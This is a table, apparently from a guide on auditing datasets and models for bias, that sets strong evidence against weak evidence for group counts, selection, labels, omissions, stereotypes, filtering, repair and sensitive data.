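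| Groups | Counts and population shares for groups and their combinations, and how the team identified group members | Percentages without counts, or only one attribute at a time |
| Selection | A comparison with outside figures, missing values by group and label, and a test for traces of the source | "The dataset is very large" |
| Labels | A second, better measure for a sample from each group, plus the annotators' instructions | One overall agreement score |
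| Omissions | The facts the model needs, and how often a hand-checked sample mentions them | A keyword count that nobody checked by reading |
| Stereotypes | Associations chosen in advance, with counts and intervals, and tests of the model's own output | One benchmark score, with no untrained baseline |
| Filtering | Removal rates by group, and readers' verdicts on a sample of rejected records | "We removed low-quality data", and no rejected records kept |
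| Repair | Results for each group before and after, on new cases with independently checked labels | Only the overall accuracy or the size of the gap |
| Sensitive data | Why the team needed it, who had access and when it will be deleted | "We don't record ethnicity, so the model can't discriminate" |
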